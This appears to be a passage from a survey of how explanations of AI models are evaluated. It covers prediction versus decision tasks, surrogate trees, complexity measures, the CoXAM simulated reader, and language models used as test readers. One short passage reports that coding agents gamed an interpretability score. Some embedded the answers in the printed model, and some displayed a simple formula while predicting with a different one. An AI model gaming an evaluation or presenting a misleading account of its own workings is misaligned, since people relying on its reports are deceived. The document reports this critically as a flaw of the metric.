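They argue that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it. A study in which eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud gives this some support. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task did, perhaps because talking made them pay attention. Thinking aloud may also have led the students in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study to trace their trees more carefully than people working in silence would.

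However, this prediction task was probably a poor one. Participants knew the true fat content, so if each of the AI's errors changed its answer, they could have matched the AI on 75% of plates by giving the true answer. They averaged 64%. When people do worse than that strategy would, the task may not reveal a difference between two explanations. The experiment shows that a prediction task can miss a difference that matters for decisions, but a better one might have revealed it.

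Baer and colleagues accept that better prediction scores may not lead to better decisions, but defend prediction as "a minimal requirement". They argue that if an explanation can't help people predict a model in a controlled setting where prior knowledge is useless, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. On this view, passing the test does not show that an explanation is useful. The apartment experiments fit this view, since people simulated the visible two-feature model well but did not make better decisions with it.

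The requirement is clearly right when people need the prediction itself, for example when an officer advises a customer on whether to apply. It is less convincing when the network's output is already on the screen. Let A be the network's accuracy, p the share of its correct outputs that the officer accepts, and q the share of its wrong outputs that the officer overrules. With two possible answers,

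share of correct decisions = A × p + (1 − A) × q

In the food experiment, when the explanation showed similar plates, people decided correctly 78% of the time if the model was right and 63% of the time if it was wrong, or about 74% overall. With ingredient lists, the rates were 81% and 48%, or about 73% overall. Accepting every answer from the model would have given 75%.

The formula doesn't include how well the officer can predict the network. An officer who can predict every output but knows nothing about lending has no reason to overrule any of them. An explanation can also raise q without helping anyone predict the network. Someone who sees that the AI has matched churros with sweet potato fries knows to distrust its answer. In this experiment, explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 68% to 74%, even though people predicted the AI poorly with the same kinds of explanation.

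Recent studies separately measure the different things an explanation might help people do. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) has one experiment each on forward simulation, counterfactual simulation, learning that lasts after the explanation is removed, and distrust of predictions on unfamiliar inputs. It also uses a placebo explanation as a control. Its subtitle calls explanations written by language models "trust heuristics rather than decision aids".

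*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) compares people's trust in an AI with its performance, which Zhang and colleagues could not do. Members of the public judge 15 classifications of skin lesions and earn a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions, so they gain nothing by reporting high or low trust. The same design would work for surrogate trees. Experimenters could give people trees of different depths for a good network and a bad one, and check whether deeper trees raise trust in both.

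A surrogate tree might also improve decisions without anyone simulating it, because a computer can flag the cases where the tree and the network disagree. On Craven and Shavlik's promoter task, the two disagreed on about 14% of cases. The network was wrong on about 40% of those and about 4% of the rest, so checking the flagged cases by hand would cover about 60% of its errors. Always siding with the tree would produce more errors, since the network was right in most of the disagreements. The gain depends on whether the person checking can find the true answer, which experiments that ask people to predict the network do not measure.

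## Estimates of simulatability made without participants

For their main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues paid 340 people for an average of 51 minutes each. A developer comparing thousands of trees cannot test each one that way. Researchers have therefore tried to use a tree's size, the time a computer takes to run it, or the answers of a simulated reader to estimate how easily people could simulate it. They have rarely checked these estimates with human participants.

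### Counting tests

The simplest estimates come from the shape of the tree. Node count is the number of tests, sometimes with the leaves included, and shows how much there is to read. Depth gives the longest path, and average path length the number of tests that an average input has to pass:

average path length = (1/N) × (total number of tests on the paths of N inputs)

Suppose a bank uses this tree:

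- Is income above $40,000? If not, refuse.
- If so, is debt above 30% of income? If so, refuse.
- If not, are savings above $5,000? If so, approve; otherwise refuse.

The tree has three tests and a depth of three. At one bank branch, 50% of applicants fail the income test, 30% pass it but have too much debt, and 20% reach the savings test. The average path length is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7. At a branch in a richer area, the shares are 10%, 20% and 70%, and the average is 2.6. Staff at the second branch use the same tree but apply about 50% more tests per applicant.

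The average path length can also be low when some paths are very long. A tree that classifies 95% of applicants with one test and the other 5% with twenty has an average path length of 1.95. That is slightly below the 2 of a complete tree of depth two, but the twenty-test cases would be tedious to work through.

Wu and colleagues chose average path length for tree regularisation because they define human simulation as stepping through every calculation, and path length counts those calculations exactly. Their argument rests on that definition, but it has some support from a study in which Slack and colleagues' participants made more mistakes with trees as the number of operations rose. However, all three counts treat every test as equally hard, whether it concerns income or an unlabelled "feature 13".

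### Timing a program instead of a person

Counting tests does not help in comparing a tree with a formula or a small network. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used two measures that work for all of them. They distilled trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies: linear formulas, trees, trees whose tests combine several features, and small networks. For each policy, they measured the seconds a computer took to choose an action and the program's size in bytes. The time stands in for the effort of working out one action, and the size for the effort of reading the whole policy, which correspond to Lipton's two kinds of simulatability.

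Raw timings would partly reflect the software, because some libraries perform many multiplications at once. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into a plain Python program that performs one operation at a time. For a task where a car must climb a hill, the unfolded linear policy computes three weighted sums of position and speed, then compares them to find the largest. Before unfolding, policies of the same kind got nearly the same scores even when they differed greatly in size.

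Trees were easier than networks when measured by time, but networks could be easier than trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. Kohler and colleagues recruited no participants and defend the method by its agreement with earlier work. The timing result matches user studies in which people found trees easier than equations, and the size result matches Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to understand than a very deep tree. Because earlier work can support either ranking, it is hard to see which one would have counted against the method.

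They also found that software took exponentially longer to verify networks with worse scores. That comparison left out trees, and it measures difficulty for a computer. A processor multiplies two numbers almost as quickly as it compares them, while most people find multiplication much harder than comparison. Qian and colleagues cite Kohler and colleagues for the protocol of their Ms. Pac-Man reading test, but the cited paper contains no test with people.

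### A simulated participant

Bin Rawshan and colleagues modelled the reader with a program called CoXAM (Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model), which imitates the habits their students described while thinking aloud. It combines a memory that fades, a noisy decision process, and a controller that trades off accuracy against time.

In the bank's original tree of depth two, the simulated reader compares an applicant's income with $40,000, then debt with 30%, and arrives at "approve". CoXAM then adds up how far the applicant was from each threshold on the path. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, income is 0.12 above its threshold, and debt is 0.10 below. The evidence E is 0.22. The chance of giving the leaf's answer and the time needed to decide are

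chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−2aE/ν²))

time = (a/E) × tanh(aE/ν²)

where a is the effort that the reader puts in and ν is the noise in the reader's thinking. With a = 2 and ν = 1, the reader answers "approve" 71% of the time and takes 3.8 seconds. An applicant further from both thresholds, with E = 0.8, would get the leaf's answer 96% of the time in 2.3 seconds. CoXAM also replaces 5% of answers with random guesses to allow for slips, and adds a second for each item read.

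If the tree is out of view, the reader has to recall it. CoXAM stores a node's feature, its threshold and each of its branches as separate memory items. Following one path through this tree takes seven items: a feature, a threshold and a branch at each of two nodes, and then the answer at the leaf. The strength of an item is

strength = ln(Σ 1/√(seconds since each use)) − mismatches + noise

and recall succeeds if the strength is above a personal threshold. An item last used 25 and 100 seconds ago has a strength of ln(0.2 + 0.1) = −1.2 before noise. Another use four seconds ago would raise it to −0.2. If each item came back 95% of the time, independently of the others, the reader would recall the whole path 70% of the time. For a path of depth three, which takes ten items, the figure would be 60%.

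The controller is a small neural network that Bin Rawshan and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward for each answer is

value = chance of matching the network − γ × time

where γ is the cost of a second. Doubling the effort in the first example raises the chance of "approve" from 71% to 85%, but the decision then takes 12.8 seconds. If the tree is right about the network, the extra effort pays only when a second costs less than about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Readers who have both a tree and weights can also choose between them. On wine, judging by the rough direction of the weights was right 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds, compared with 72.1% and 8.7 seconds for following the tree. The tree is the better choice for anyone who values a second at more than about 1.4 points.

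In the evidence formula, every test on the path adds to E, so a simulated reader who can see the tree becomes more reliable on longer paths if effort stays the same. Slack and colleagues found the opposite in people. The experiment that supplied CoXAM's data was unlikely to expose this problem, because it compared only depths two and three and found no significant difference.

### How well CoXAM fits people

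Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared CoXAM's forward accuracy with people's in the experiment's twelve conditions. The correlation was 0.91 and the typical error was 1.8 percentage points. But they had first adjusted three numbers for each participant (the recall threshold, the noise and the time penalty) to fit that person's answers on the same 40 trials. Noise affects accuracy whether or not the tree is in view, while the recall threshold matters mainly when the tree is hidden. Adjusting both can therefore bring CoXAM's average accuracy with the tree in view and with it hidden close to people's, even if people don't think the way CoXAM does.

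Comparing CoXAM with simpler programs is more informative. One such program follows the tree but sometimes makes mistakes, with one adjustable number for the mistakes. On wine, CoXAM gave people's answers a typical probability of 62%, against 51% for the tree follower, which is barely better than a coin toss. On mushrooms, the figures were 60% and 58%, and the tree follower scored better on a criterion that penalises extra adjustable numbers. For the mushroom tree, modelling memory and strategy therefore added little to the assumption that people follow the tree and make some mistakes.

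In the counterfactual task, Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoXAM to which attribute people changed and by how much, but not to whether the change worked. CoXAM's success rates were therefore closer to being real predictions, but they matched people's success rates less well, with a correlation of 0.72 and a typical error of 5.5 points. A stronger test would be to fit the model to one group and predict how another group will do with a tree that neither group has seen. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to form hypotheses before a user study, not to replace the study.

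### Language models as readers

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used language models instead of human readers. They fitted many kinds of model to artificial data and showed GPT-4o only the printed form of each. They then asked it what the model would predict for a given input, or what value a feature would need for the prediction to reach a target. On 157 questions, a tree with eight leaves scored 0.66, a linear regression 0.69, and a neural network called TabPFN 0.17. GPT-4o's answers were checked against the fitted model's output on some questions and against the formula that generated the data on others, so the score doesn't measure only how well it could predict the model.

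When GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-4o, the new scores correlated with the old at 0.83 and 0.85. This shows that different language models rate readability similarly, but Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures what people find interpretable.

The score is also open to cheating. Singh and colleagues had coding agents design new models to score well on 43 practice questions, and some agents wrote the answers into the printed form. Other designs printed a simple formula but used a more complicated one to make the predictions. The printed formula is then a surrogate for the complicated one, and anyone who relies on it needs to know its fidelity.

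*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 people with GPT-4o and a small Mistral model on the same task, classifying six irises with LIME explanations, similar flowers or no explanation. The study scored answers against the true species. People's accuracy differed significantly from both language models' with LIME and with no explanation, and from GPT-4o's with similar flowers. The choice of explanation affected people's accuracy but made no significant difference to GPT-4o's, so a test using only GPT-4o would have missed the effect on people.

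Wang and colleagues collected 38 responses from each language model to match the number of people, but these did not vary as responses from 38 separate readers would. For ratings of how understandable the explanations were, the F statistic, which compares the differences between explanations with the spread of responses to each one, was 23 for people and 5,385 for GPT-4o. On a five-point scale, a value that large means GPT-4o's ratings of the same explanation barely varied.

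Other results are more favourable. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) reran a user study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models instead of people, and reproduced most of the original conclusions. Agreement with the original study varied with the model and with settings such as memory. *ConSim* (2025) cites this result in support of large simulated studies, but says they do not replace studies with real people.

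A simulated reader may also get the right answer without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* ran a test like *ConSim*'s on text classifiers, using equal numbers of cases that the classifier got right and wrong, so always giving the true label would score 50%. On several data sets, a language model that saw only the task and the class names scored above 70%, so it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. When the task was to tell dentists from physicians and surgeons, a description of "dentist" in terms of teeth and dentistry earned the same average score, 0.712, as one about scholarship and professors.

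Hiding the class names caused a different problem, because the best-scoring explanation only revealed which hidden label meant "surgeon" and did not describe how the classifier worked. The paper recommends including such an uninformative explanation as a control. It tested language models of up to 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models may use explanations better.

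A stronger model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for a person, though. An ordinary program can follow any tree without error, including the drone trees with 1,800 tests. As language models approach that accuracy, their scores become less useful for predicting which trees people will misread. A useful simulated reader would have to make the same mistakes as people on the same trees and inputs. In *Pando* (2026), one language model writes a decision rule and another applies it to new inputs. The researchers also check whether the rule names the features that really matter, which would be a useful addition to accuracy.

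### Equal scores for a faithful and an unfaithful tree

Suppose someone takes the bank's tree of depth two and swaps "approve" and "refuse" at every leaf. The new tree has the same three tests, depth and average path length. Its program takes a computer just as long to run and occupies the same number of bytes, because two leaves still hold each answer. A simulated reader can follow its paths just as easily. But if the original tree had a fidelity of 90%, the new one has a fidelity of 10%.

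Kohler and colleagues also report each policy's reward but, as the corridor example showed, reward is no substitute for fidelity.

CoXAM's published accuracy includes the tree's errors, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues scored the simulated answers against the network's outputs. This required running the network on every case.

An estimate of how accurately people read a tree can help predict how often they would match the network, once the tree's fidelity has been measured on the same inputs. Any error in the estimate widens the range of possible agreement with the network. If a simulated reader matches a tree of 90% fidelity on 86% of cases, and the rate for people could be 5 points higher or lower, people could match the network on anywhere from 71% to 100% of cases.
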